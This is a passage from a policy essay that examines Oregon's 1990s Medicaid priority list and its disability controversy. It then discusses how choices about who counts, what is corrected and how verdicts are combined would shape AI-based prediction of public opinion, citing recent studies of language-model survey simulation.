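More than half of the participants, and two thirds by Bodenheimer's figures, worked in health care. Two thirds were college graduates and 5% were on Medicaid. Roggin adds that 93% were white and a third had household incomes over $50,000. Medicaid covered roughly 8% of the state's population, so its recipients' representation ratio was about 0.6, close to that of the renters who spoke about housing in Arlington. But the list was going to govern the care of people on Medicaid and hardly anyone else. Measured against that population, the ratio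 was 0.05. Including the poor people who would soon qualify for the program doesn't raise the ratio much, since fewer than 10% of participants had incomes below the poverty line.

Organizations representing Medicaid patients took an active part in the commission's work, and the commission held 12 public hearings. But most of the people who discussed what poor patients could do without would never be on the program, and many of them earned their living by providing the treatments.

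The meetings produced 13 broad values, among them prevention, quality of life, equity and personal responsibility. Few people would reject any of these, but they don't determine whether a hip replacement should come before a course of antidepressants, so somebody had to turn them into a ranking.

### The survey

A telephone survey reached a much wider range of people than the meetings. In early 1990, interviewers from Oregon State University called randomly generated numbers and completed 1,001 interviews of 30 to 40 minutes each. They described 6 limitations, such as needing a wheelchair, and 23 symptoms or health problems, such as headaches. They asked respondents to imagine each as permanent and rate it from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health).

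The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised Congress, explains in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992) how the commission used the answers. For each symptom, the commission subtracted a person's rating from the rating that person gave the best possible health, then divided by 100. Someone who rated the best health 90 and having trouble talking 72 therefore had a loss of 0.18. The commission then averaged these losses over all respondents. The average loss was 0.37 for using a wheelchair or walker under one's own control, and 0.56, the largest in the survey, for being in bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else.

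These losses partly reflected the order of the questions. The commission had adapted a scale that the psychologist Robert Kaplan and colleagues developed in California, where the corresponding losses were 0.06 and 0.08. Oregon's interviewers described several limitations together, then removed them one at a time, and the analysts calculated each loss by subtraction. The wheelchair was the last limitation left, so respondents compared it with perfect health. Interviewers described blackouts and comas only in combination with living in a nursing home, using a wheelchair and needing help to eat, so these symptoms seemed to add little. Their loss was 0.11, smaller than the loss for headaches, although no respondent had said that a coma is better than a headache or could have noticed that the survey would imply it.

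Thirty-eight percent of respondents, and half of those at or below the poverty line, gave at least one answer that contradicted another, such as rating an earache above the best possible health. The commission kept all the answers because removing the inconsistent ones changed the averages little and would have made the sample less representative.

### The formula and the first list

Doctors supplied the other numbers. Panels of specialists estimated what would happen to a patient with and without each treatment, how long the benefit would last and what it would cost. The commission could then score each pairing of a condition with a treatment:

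score = cost ÷ (years of benefit × (quality of life with treatment − quality of life without it))

Quality of life is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Perfect health counts as 1, death as 0, and any other state as 1 minus the loss from the survey. A lower score means a higher rank. Hadorn notes in *Oregon priority setting process* that dividing cost by expected benefit is the traditional rule in cost-effectiveness analysis, since buying the cheapest health first gets the most health out of a fixed budget.

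The Office of Technology Assessment worked through the quality-of-life part for painful periods, using the ratings that women gave. Without treatment, a patient has a 90% chance of pain and discharge (a loss of 0.307) and a 10% chance of sexual difficulties (a loss of 0.256). Treatment reduces these chances to 20% and 5%, and gives her a 75% chance of perfect health:

without treatment: 0.90 × 0.693 + 0.10 × 0.744 = 0.698

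with treatment: 0.20 × 0.693 + 0.05 × 0.744 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.926

gain: 0.926 − 0.698 = 0.228

The gain is 0.261 with men's ratings, because men thought the symptoms were worse than women did. Men's ratings therefore raised the priority of a treatment that only women would need. Using women's ratings alone would have moved the treatment ten lines down the list.

To see how costs enter, take some invented figures. Suppose a tooth cap costs $50 and improves quality of life by 0.1 for 5 years, while removing an inflamed appendix costs $5,000 and adds 0.95 for 40 years:

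tooth cap: $50 ÷ (5 × 0.1) = $100 per year of full health

appendix surgery: $5,000 ÷ (40 × 0.95) = $132 per year of full health

The tooth cap ranks higher, although the surgery does 76 times as much good for its patient, who would probably die without it.

The real list, released in May 1990, ranked about 2,000 procedures and had the same problem. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) reports that the state might have covered tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis under this list. Treatments for thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked above treatments for cystic fibrosis and AIDS. Every commissioner, doctor or not, disagreed with the result, and they dropped it.

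DiPrete and Coffman blame the formula because, in their view, it can measure what it costs to remedy a condition but not how important it is to treat it. This is a little unfair, since the bottom half of the formula does measure how much a patient gains. But it gives no extra weight to the patients who are worst off. In my invented example, $5,000 would buy either 100 tooth caps, which add up to 50 years of full health, or treatment that saves one life, which adds 38. Many people would save the life anyway. Respondents rated conditions one at a time, and no interviewer asked them how many bad teeth would outweigh a death, so the answer came from the formula and not from them.

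Poor data may have been just as much to blame. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the 1990 list with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found almost no correlation (−0.08). If the formula had worked as intended, cost-effective treatments should have ranked high. The 1990 list was probably not well computed, so it is weak evidence about how the public would react to a ranking that was.

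### The second list

The commissioners then ranked broad kinds of care themselves. They sorted treatments into 17 categories and condensed the 13 values from the meetings into three weighted criteria: value to society (40), value to the individual patient (20) and being essential to basic care (40). Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that barely help came last. The survey ratings still helped to order treatments within a category.

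Finally, the commissioners moved items that seemed out of place, shifting 40% of the 709 items by at least 50 places, Roggin reports. An official of the Office of Technology Assessment told Congress that the commissioners' personal judgments had overshadowed the computed ranking. The commission recommended funding the first 640 items, and in June 1991 the legislature funded 587.

The commissioners said they were acting as representatives of the people, and they had spent months listening to the public. But eleven other commissioners could have given the individual patient a weight of 40 instead of 20, and nothing in the meetings or the survey would have shown that weight to be wrong.

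### The refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way and applied for it in August 1991. Louis Sullivan, the secretary of health and human services, refused on August 3, 1992. The Americans with Disabilities Act, a 1990 law that forbids public bodies to discriminate against disabled people, had largely come into force about a week earlier. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reprints the analysis in which Sullivan's department found considerable evidence that the ranking rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's.

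The department objected mainly to the survey, which it thought "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". It cited research finding that people without a disability underrate life with one, and pointed out that the commission's own report had noticed this in its data. It also objected to the commissioners' use of "quality of life" and "ability to function" when they moved items by hand. It singled out two decisions. The list put liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis below the funding line and those for other cirrhosis well above it, with no apparent medical reason. The list also excluded life support for the very smallest premature babies.

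The survey data do show the gap. Of the respondents who rated using a wheelchair or walker, 922 had never needed one and put the loss at 0.385 on average. The 78 who had needed one put it at 0.238. The commission averaged everybody equally:

(922 × 0.385 + 78 × 0.238) ÷ 1,000 = 0.37

Leaving out all 78 experienced respondents would have changed the result by about 0.01, so their answers had almost no influence on the number that was supposed to describe their lives.

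Using the survey's average could lower a treatment's priority or raise it. If a treatment saves a patient's life but leaves him using a wheelchair, its gain is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63 with the average and 0.76 with the experienced respondents' rating. The average therefore understates the value of saving him, and the department's complaint is right about this kind of treatment. If a treatment prevents someone from needing a wheelchair at all, its gain is 0.37 with the average but only 0.24 with the experienced rating, so the outsiders' pessimism raises its priority. The Office of Technology Assessment found that using experienced people's ratings usually moved treatments down the list.

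The two agencies also disagreed about how much the survey mattered. The department relied on an analysis in which a constant 0.5 replaced every survey value. More than 120 items moved at least 30 places, and one moved 161. But this test removes all information about how bad any condition is, so it measures the effect of using a survey at all more than the effect of bias in it. The Office of Technology Assessment's test measures the effect of bias better, because it replaced the average ratings with those of people who had experienced each condition. In a ranking by category and net benefit, 45 items moved by ten lines or more and six crossed the funding line, three in each direction. This suggests the bias was real but changed few decisions about coverage.

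### Was the refusal justified?

Many people in Oregon thought the refusal was political. A presidential election was three months away, and Bodenheimer, who calls the grounds "somewhat questionable", reports the suspicion that President Bush feared being labeled the "rationing president". Governor Barbara Roberts argued that disability groups had helped set the priorities, that the list favored preventing and treating disability, and that it would not apply to disabled people until 1993. Sullivan replied that only disabled people on one federal benefit were exempt until then, and that disability organizations had written to him with strong objections.

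There were also legal arguments against the refusal. In 1985 the Supreme Court had allowed Tennessee to cut Medicaid's hospital coverage from 20 days to 14 because the limit was the same for everyone, even though disabled patients were more likely to need the longer stay. The health policy scholar Alexander Capron accepted that the 1990 law might forbid a rule that expressly denies care to a group because of its disability, but he thought it absurd to read the law as preventing a state with limited money from treating other conditions first.

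I'm not persuaded that politics explains the whole refusal. The Justice Department had raised the conflict with the disability law early in 1992, and the former head of the federal Medicaid agency said the plan would have won approval without the department's legal opinion. The Clinton administration also made Oregon change its method, even though Clinton had supported the plan as a candidate.

The argument over quality-of-life measures continued after 1993. Terdal's testimony supported a 2024 bill to ban one such measure, the quality-adjusted life year, from the list. The Oregon Health Authority shared some of the worry, but in response to an earlier bill it had warned that banning all quality-of-life measures would probably reduce disabled people's access to services.

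### The revisions

In November 1992 the commission submitted a new list that did not use the survey. It ranked treatments by how well they prevented death, then by how well they returned patients to a symptom-free state, then by cost. It also put all liver transplants for cirrhosis on one line. In January 1993 the Justice Department advised that the second criterion was still a problem, since some disabled people can never be free of symptoms. The Clinton administration approved the plan on March 19, 1993, subject to 29 conditions, the first of which was to drop that criterion. The commission then ranked treatments by how well they prevented death and then by cost, broke any ties alphabetically, and again moved items by hand.

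Oddly, the change of method made little difference. Bodenheimer reports that 85% of items had almost the same rank in the November list as before. Any sensible method may put treatable meningitis near the top and untreatable cancer near the bottom. Removing a biased survey had also given the eleven commissioners more discretion, and they may have moved items to where they had already decided those items belonged. DiPrete and Coffman lend some support to this second explanation. They write that because the government had excluded most measures of health outcomes, the commissioners' own judgment became more important, and many public values now entered the list through that judgment.

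### Who chose, and who could object

The people at the meetings were not representative of the public, and a better way of choosing participants could have fixed that. The survey already had a fairly representative sample, but it went wrong by giving equal weight to everyone's guess about conditions that few of them had experienced. Interviewing ten thousand people instead of a thousand would have produced the same average with a smaller margin of error. Equal weight is easier to defend when asking how much tax money to spend on health, because everyone pays, than when asking what it is like to use a wheelchair.

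Most of the choices that shaped the list belonged to the commission, and the people who could overturn them were mainly in Washington:

| Choice | Who made it | Who could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose care the list would govern | The legislature | Voters and the federal health department |
| The survey questions and their order | The commission, adapting Kaplan's scale | Congressional analysts, after the fact |
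| Equal weight for every respondent | The commission | The federal health department, which had the survey removed |
| The cost-utility formula | The commission | The commissioners themselves, who dropped it |
| Category weights and moves by hand | The commissioners | The federal health department, in part |
| The funding line | The legislature | Voters and the federal Medicaid agency |

Disability organizations had no vote on the commission's method, but they got it changed because a department with a veto listened to them. They could also object in detail because the commission had published its list and survey results. Poor people without insurance had no comparable ally. The department's refusal delayed the plan's approval by more than seven months, and the plan later added over 100,000 people to Medicaid.

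A sympathetic doctor may have been the most useful way for individual patients to get around the list. The law protected doctors from lawsuits for withholding a treatment below the line, but it didn't stop them from providing it. Most patients belonged to health plans that received a fixed payment per member, and Bodenheimer found that these plans often approved treatments the list excluded. One plan paid $75,000 for a nine-year-old with a brain tumor to have chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant.

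## Choices made before any prediction: who counts, what is corrected, how verdicts are combined

Better data would have prevented some of Oregon's mistakes. Interviewers could have reached more wheelchair users, and doctors could have supplied better cost figures. But better data could not have settled whether a guess about life in a wheelchair should count as much as experience of it, or whether a hundred tooth caps are worth more than a life. The relocation objection is hardest to answer when it rests on choices like these, because it then applies even if the predictions are perfectly accurate. Suppose a predictor could give any person's answer to any question without error. Its operator would still have to decide whose answers to collect, how well informed to imagine those people being, and how to combine the answers into one verdict.

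Seth Baum (2020) groups such decisions under standing, measurement and aggregation in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses proposals to have AI systems act on society's values. He argued that designers must settle all three at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out", because these decisions determine how the AI would figure it out.

Even if an AI system's predictions were perfectly accurate, someone would have to choose how to measure people's values. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI system could learn her values by recording her driving, or by asking her how fast people ought to drive. A perfect predictor would predict both correctly, but the two results would conflict. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the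 present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Much of the spread seems to come from how researchers asked. Baum treats idealization as another way of measuring people's values, but it needs separate attention because an operator who idealizes sets aside what people say now.

### A hundred people and eight verdicts

An invented country of 100 people must decide whether to permit embryo selection for some trait. Sixty would each gain 1 from permission, on a scale of how much better or worse a person's life goes. Twenty-five would each lose 1. The other 15 would each lose 6; they might be people who live with the trait and would lose services and company as it became rare. Everyone votes for whatever benefits them, and the predictor gets every vote, gain and loss right.

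A majority vote permits selection, 60 to 40. Adding up the gains and losses forbids it:

(60 × 1) − (25 × 1) − (15 × 6) = −55

If 200 future people who would each gain 1 also have standing, permission wins under both rules, by 260 votes to 40 and by a total of +145. If the future people are left out, but 15 of the 60 supporters would change sides after hearing from those worst affected, the vote forbids selection by 55 votes to 45. Those 15 still stand to gain, but they no longer think the gain is worth the harm.

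| Who has standing | Which opinions count | Majority vote | Sum of gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 living people | Present opinions | Permit, 60 to 40 | Forbid, −55 |
| 100 living people | Opinions after the hearing | Forbid, 45 to 55 | Forbid, −55 |
| Living people and 200 future people | Present opinions | Permit, 260 to 40 | Permit, +145 |
| Living people and 200 future people | Opinions after the hearing | Permit, 245 to 55 | Permit, +145 |

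Every forecast in the table is correct, but five of the eight combinations lead to permission and the other three to a ban. An operator could therefore get whichever verdict they wanted without falsifying anything.

### Who has standing

If the 200 future people are counted, they decide the matter, so a government needs a reason to include or exclude them. (Knowing what they will want is a separate problem.) The usual principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. Robert Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, defends a very broad version that includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. This avoids a circularity in the narrower version, where nobody could list the participants until the decision had been made, because whom a decision affects depends on what the participants decide, and that depends on who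 they are. Philosophers dispute this, and *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the narrower principle, which covers only the people actually affected.

Goodin accepts that, on his version, almost any decision could affect almost anyone, so ideally everybody in the world would vote on everything. He grants that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable in the world as it is. He also argues that including people whom a decision doesn't affect does no harm, because someone who votes purely on self-interest and has nothing at stake will vote at random. Random votes cancel out on average, but they can change the result when the margin is small. If 1,000 people with nothing at stake voted at random alongside the 100 in the example, they would overturn the majority for permission about a quarter of the time. Few people would vote at random on embryo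 selection anyway, since many who will never have another child hold firm views on what other parents should do.

A government could instead take the existing community as given and say that democracy begins once its membership is settled. Goodin thinks this absurd, because nobody could then object on democratic grounds to an electorate without women or the working class. Another option is to include everyone whom the law binds, a principle that Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstruct sympathetically in *Enfranchising all subjected*. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so even this principle extends the vote beyond the border.

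No vote can settle which principle is right, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Gustaf Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement, which went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the UK government spoke for the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist might have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either boundary arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, and a further referendum on who should vote would have raised the same dispute about who could take part in it.

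The political theorists Frederick Whelan and Robert Dahl concluded that democratic theory cannot solve this problem. Arrhenius disagrees. He separates democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, from democracy as a method of making decisions, and uses the ideal to judge the method. On that approach, one electorate can be fairer than another even if nobody has voted on it, which seems right. But somebody still has to choose the ideal and apply it to hard cases, and predictions cannot do either. In the past, people who already had the vote have usually made these decisions. Baum notes, for example, that women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

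### What to correct

In the example, 15 supporters became opponents after hearing from the worst affected, which seems to be an improvement because they now know more. If the people who stand to gain could speak too, 10 of the 25 mild opponents might come over to their side, and the vote would then be 55 to 45 for permission. A perfect predictor could forecast both discussions, and also what would happen if the worst affected spoke last or for twice as long, but somebody would still have to decide which of these imaginary discussions is the proper correction.

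*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal to act on people's corrected wishes. Yudkowsky meant it for a superintelligent AI, not a legislature, but it involves the same choices. The AI would work out what people would want if they had the missing facts and more time to think, were more the people they wish to be, and had matured together.

Yudkowsky measures the distance of a correction by how hard it would be to explain to the person. The friend who asked for orange juice would accept the lemonade at once. Other corrections would take years of education to explain, and the most distant would baffle people. Yudkowsky says that people helping a friend should stop where the friend would no longer readily agree, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a man's wishes while the man protests. He sets this strict limit because people are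 bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for those people's own good. A perfect predictor would solve only the first problem. Since officials and companies would direct a forecast about embryo selection, the strict limit seems right for it, although Yudkowsky relaxes the limit for a superintelligence.

The starting set is everyone now alive. Animals, the dead and future people are included only if the living, once corrected, would want them included. Yudkowsky still says he values the future of the people who come later, who he thinks may number in the trillions or more. Arbital defends the boundary partly on practical grounds, since the living are already part of politics and the dead can't complain about being left out. Young children and isolated tribes can't complain either, but the article includes them, in part because they will be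 present in the world that results. That reason applies just as well to most future people. A commenter on the same page lists other starting sets that someone might defend, such as all humans who have ever lived, or the living weighted by their current influence.

Baum doubts that idealization reliably improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which would end humanity if everyone acted on it. Baum says nobody knows whether such cases are typical. He also questions Yudkowsky's preference for imagining people who mature together, because groups are prone to groupthink and to favoring their own members, and philosophers have done much of their best work alone.

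### How to combine the verdicts

Majority voting ignores how much each person stands to lose. In the example, the 15 people who stand to lose most are outvoted even though their votes count in full. If supporters had packed a real hearing, the predictor would correct for the skewed attendance, but those 15 would still be outvoted.

An accurate forecast of the majority could even leave the worst affected worse off than an unequal hearing would. Suppose people attend a hearing in proportion to what they have at stake, so that everyone who would lose 6 comes, and one in six of everybody else. About 10 supporters would then face 4 mild opponents and all 15 of the worst affected, and the hearing would reject permission by 19 to 10. Unequal attendance would have weighted people roughly by their stakes, as adding up the gains and losses does, and the forecast would remove that protection.

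Actual attendance doesn't match stakes so closely. In Massachusetts, the neighbors with something to lose came to the meetings, but the people who might have lived in the new homes did not. People with a great deal at stake may also be unable to attend. Hearings therefore give extra weight to intense minorities that can organize, and little or none to the rest. Prediction could correct that inequality but not majority domination, because an accurate forecast of a majority verdict still leaves the minority outvoted.

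Yudkowsky saw the same danger in his own proposal. He wanted strong wishes to count for more than weak ones, so that a muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a clear and strong preference of 10%. But he also imagined a selfish 80% whose corrected wishes would be to strip the other 20% of their say, and he called this "a real possibility". He refused to prevent it with a bill of rights because he thought that programmers who wrote one would be taking over the world, and that he himself would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He would let the programmers shut the system down but not steer its decisions, so the minority's last protection would be the conscience of whoever could shut it down.

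Supermajority rules protect minorities better, but they also favor the existing law. Goodin supports them for some purposes, including the protection of entrenched minorities. If changing the law took two thirds of the vote, the 60 supporters could not lift Germany's ban on embryo selection, and the 40 opponents could not impose one in the United States, where clinics already sell it. Arbital suggests that where people's wishes do not cohere, an AI should leave the matter alone, as it would with pizza toppings. A state cannot do this with embryo selection, because doing nothing keeps its current law in force.

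Adding up gains and losses protects the 15 only if the scale is long enough to record how much they lose. Selection is forbidden when each of them loses more than about 2.3 (35 ÷ 15). If the operator's scale runs from −2 to +2, as a five-point survey question might, their recorded loss shrinks from 6 to 2 each and the total becomes +5, which permits selection. Without any limit on the scale, a few people with extreme views could outweigh everyone else. Baum notes that many people hold values they would not trade for anything, so the measured strength of their views could be infinite on both sides, and capping it would misrepresent what they believe.

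Equality doesn't require majority rule either. Saunders, in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argues that none of the three ideas in the title entails another. Officials could draw a single ballot at random and follow it, which gives everyone an equal chance of deciding. Opponents of selection would then have a 40% chance of getting a ban. But the draw could also pick one of the rare voters with terrible wishes. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agrees with a critic, Thomas Cederborg, that such a lottery is unsafe even as the fallback when negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. The lottery is then worth at most (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would give up almost everything to avoid it.

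With three options, there may be no majority verdict to predict. Baum describes a puzzle from the Marquis de Condorcet, which also arises with embryo selection. Divide the public into equal thirds:

- One third would rather permit selection for any trait than for disease only, and likes a ban least.
- Another third likes "disease only" best, then a ban, then any trait.
- The last third wants a ban, but would rather permit any trait than single out disease, which they think insults people who live with one.

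"Any trait" beats "disease only" by two thirds to one third, "disease only" beats "ban" by the same margin, and "ban" beats "any trait". If the operator compares "any trait" with "disease only" first and then compares the winner with "ban", "ban" wins. If the first pair is "disease only" and "ban", "any trait" wins, and if it is "ban" and "any trait", "disease only" wins. The operator can therefore choose the result by choosing the order, even though every forecast is correct.

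### Asking the public to choose the rules

In the example, an operator cannot escape these choices by asking the predictor which rules the public wants, because the answer depends on how people's preferences are combined. Suppose people judge a rule only by the verdict it would bring them. The 60 supporters want a majority vote, because it gives permission, and the 40 opponents want to add up gains and losses. If the operator chooses between the two rules by majority vote, majority voting wins. If the operator chooses by adding up gains and losses, adding up wins, because the group's losses from permission exceed its gains by 55.

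Deciding who has standing raises the same problem. If the operator adds up gains and losses, admitting the 200 future people changes the verdict from a ban to permission. The 100 living people would lose 55 overall from that change, so the total effect of admitting the future people is negative if only the living are counted and positive if all 300 are.

People may well choose rules on principle, without working out which side they help, and a predictor might then find wide agreement on one rule. The operator would still need to decide how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky's AI would go through a similar process, since its first task is to determine what humanity would want in its place. He admits that different starting points may lead to different results, each best by its own standard, and that the programmers choose where to start. He writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity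 is still a decision," and accepts that the programmers cannot avoid having influence, though he does not think they deserve a bigger vote than anyone else.

### Who makes these choices in practice

The developer of a language model makes the first choice about who counts by selecting the text that the model learns from and the people who rate its answers. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) warns that a model trained on so many human viewpoints may only average the opinions in its text, or repeat the tolerant institutional language that its trainers rewarded. An average over text gives more weight to people who write a lot. In either case, the model would not provide the hoped-for "view from everywhere", which would remove the need to choose among people.

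The client then makes most of the other choices, from wording the question to publishing the forecast. A health ministry and an association of fertility clinics could commission forecasts from the same model and make different choices at each step. The government decides whether a forecast has any force, and it could also be the client.

People often make these choices without noticing. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that methods for matching AI systems to human values tend to rely on combining people's views, "often implicitly or indirectly". Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a crude example. It learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it to produce obscenities by repeatedly sending them. Users who sent more messages had more influence, a rule Seth Baum calls "vote early and often", and there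 is no sign that Microsoft wanted it.

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) find the same omission in more careful systems. Every method of summarizing the public's will assumes something about what makes a result representative, and designers seldom state that assumption. Pol.is, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements, favors statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. In the example, that rule would probably reject both permission and a ban, and favor a statement that both the 60 and the 15 could accept.

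People outside the project can also influence even a perfect predictor by changing the public whose verdict it predicts. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers how someone might alter society's values to influence an AI that follows them. At the extreme, the methods include fertility policy and genocide, which change who is counted. The milder methods are not unique to prediction, since advertisers and political parties already try to change voters' minds before elections.

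### Whether people can object

The reply that public processes have directors too applies to each of these choices. Baum agrees that questions of standing, measurement and aggregation come up whenever a group decides anything, with or without AI. Goodin asks who drew the constituencies and who set the agenda in ordinary elections. Officials decide whom to invite to a citizens' jury, what it discusses and how it votes. Baum also allows that designers who follow society's views may impose fewer of their own views than designers who program in an ethical theory.

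Critics usually answer that people can challenge a public process, but the record is mixed. In many Massachusetts towns, nobody told tenants about hearings, so they have had little chance to object. Goodin recalls that middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 were in no hurry to extend it to the workers who had hoped for their help. Some of the more successful challenges have been to calculations. Disability organizations got Oregon's survey removed, and the US government dropped the box that inflated its comment counts, which outsiders had been able to test.

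A predictor could be open to challenge, and in one respect more open than a jury. Its operator could publish the verdict under every combination of choices, as in the table, and let anyone rerun it with another rule, whereas rerunning a jury with different jurors would take much longer. Revel and Pénigaud want designers to make their choices explicit so that other people can question and revise them, and they warn against treating the results as binding. Yudkowsky leaned the other way about his superintelligence, guessing that even seeing its reasoning would hurt people, because they should work out their own philosophies.

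The organizer of a jury and the operator of a predictor still differ in when they learn the result. The organizer chooses the agenda and the speakers without knowing the verdict, and needs months and new jurors to try again. The operator of a perfect predictor can see all eight verdicts, and the verdict under every order of speakers, before announcing anything. Yudkowsky worried about this temptation and would allow programmers about three tries if the first result was unacceptable, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). On a yes-or-no question, two tries can be enough to get either answer. Greater accuracy makes this problem worse, because the operator of a poor predictor can't be sure which choice will lead to which verdict.

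A government could have an independent body decide who counts, what is corrected and how verdicts are combined before anyone runs the model. It would be hard to prove that no one had first tried the question privately on a similar model. But opponents could also run a similar model and publish the choices that reverse the verdict. Congressional analysts did something like this when they recalculated Oregon's list with different ratings, although only a federal refusal made the state change its method.

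## Predicting the views of people who stayed away, and checking the error for each group

Unlike the error-free predictor in the country of 100 people, real predictors make many mistakes, and those mistakes may mostly affect the people whom public processes already serve poorly. An operator who claims to speak for people who stayed away therefore has to show how inaccurate the predictions are for those people in particular.

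A government that wanted to know what its whole population thinks about embryo selection could reweight an ordinary survey. It could also ask a language model to answer as different kinds of people, build digital twins of a panel of volunteers, or retrain a model on choices people have already made.

### Reweighting a survey

Survey researchers were correcting for people who don't reply long before language models existed. Suppose a town asks 200 residents whether to permit selection against serious disease. Renters are 39% of the town, as in Arlington, but only 40 of the 200 replies come from renters. Thirty of those renters are in favor, and so are 64 of the 160 homeowners, so the raw result is 94 out of 200, or 47%. *Poststratification* estimates each group separately and then weights the groups by their true share of the population:

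(0.39 × 75%) + (0.61 × 40%) = 54%

The majority changes sides without any new replies, because each renter who replied now counts as almost two people and each homeowner as about three quarters of one.

With more characteristics, the groups quickly become too small. Dividing Americans by 2 sexes, 6 age bands, 5 levels of education, 4 ethnic groups and 50 states gives 12,000 cells, and a survey of 1,500 people leaves most of them empty. Statisticians fill the gaps with a multilevel regression, which estimates how much each characteristic shifts opinion across the whole sample and uses those shifts to predict opinion in every cell. The estimate for a cell stays close to its respondents' answers when there are many of them, but moves most of the way toward the answers of similar people elsewhere when there are only one or two. The analyst then adds up the cells in proportion to census counts.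 This procedure is called multilevel regression and poststratification.

The method gets a lot of information from a small survey, but it makes small groups with unusual views look closer to average than they are, especially when it has little data on them. It also assumes that people who didn't reply think like the people in their cell who did, and the survey itself can't show whether that is true. In Massachusetts, for example, weighting the speakers at housing meetings by age and sex would barely have changed the skew in their opinions.

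### Prompts, twins and retraining

A language model could do the regression's job for each cell. In *demographic prompting*, the operator gives the model brief descriptions of people, in the proportions found in the population, and has it answer as each one. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with Americans on about 1,500 survey questions and found that the answers of those models, which are now long out of date, matched the opinions of many demographic groups poorly.

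*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) describes a subtler problem that newer language models still have. A simulated population can have the right percentage on every question but combine the answers in ways no real person does. Kumagae and Kaneko measured how far each real respondent in two American surveys was from the nearest simulated one, on a scale where 1 is the distance expected from a second sample of real people. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A simple program that drew each answer separately from the real percentages scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, better than all six models on both surveys. Some stronger models came close to that program or beat it, but none matched a statistical model that also kept track of which answers go together. The comparison somewhat favors the statistical programs, because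 the researchers fitted them to the same respondents they were trying to match.

This may not matter for a yes-or-no verdict, because only the total counts. It matters more if the operator wants to find a compromise, which requires knowing, for example, how many people who oppose selection on religious grounds would accept it for a fatal disease.

For a digital twin, the operator replaces the short description in the prompt with an interview transcript or hundreds of survey answers. *Fine-tuning* changes the model itself. The operator gives it many descriptions of real people, each paired with a choice that person made, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual choice more probable. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that AI systems vote on behalf of small investors in mutual funds, notes that fine-tuning can improve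 accuracy but make a model less general. For example, a model trained only on votes about environmental proposals may predict votes on other subjects poorly.

### Filling in a small sample in Brazil

The most encouraging result for inclusion comes from Gudiño-Rosero's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Each policy's score was its win rate, the number of times people chose it divided by the number of times it appeared.

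Gudiño-Rosero then treated 5% of these people, about 13, as if they were the only participants. They made some 33 choices each, so each policy appeared only about 13 times and the win rates were very noisy. These win rates accounted for about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Gudiño-Rosero next fine-tuned language models on the choices of the 13 and used them to predict the choices of about 50 others from demographic descriptions. Adding the predicted choices raised the figure to about 75%. When the starting sample was a quarter of the participants, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points, and Gudiño-Rosero claims a benefit only for samples below about 30%.

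In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also predicted individual choices better than a rule based only on political leaning. Under that rule, left-wing participants always choose Lula's policies and right-wing participants always choose Bolsonaro's. The best model predicted 77% of choices correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

This is evidence that a model can recover some of the opinions of people who said nothing. But the absent people in the test were other volunteers on the same political website, so it shows little about Brazilians who would never visit one. The 75% also measures only how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together across policies, so a model could do well on it while greatly overstating support for every popular policy. The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, predicted liberals better than conservatives and college graduates better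 than everyone else, even after Gudiño-Rosero balanced the training data. The gain was also larger when a model filled in further choices for people who had already made some than when it predicted the choices of people who had made none.

### How much the real survey contributes

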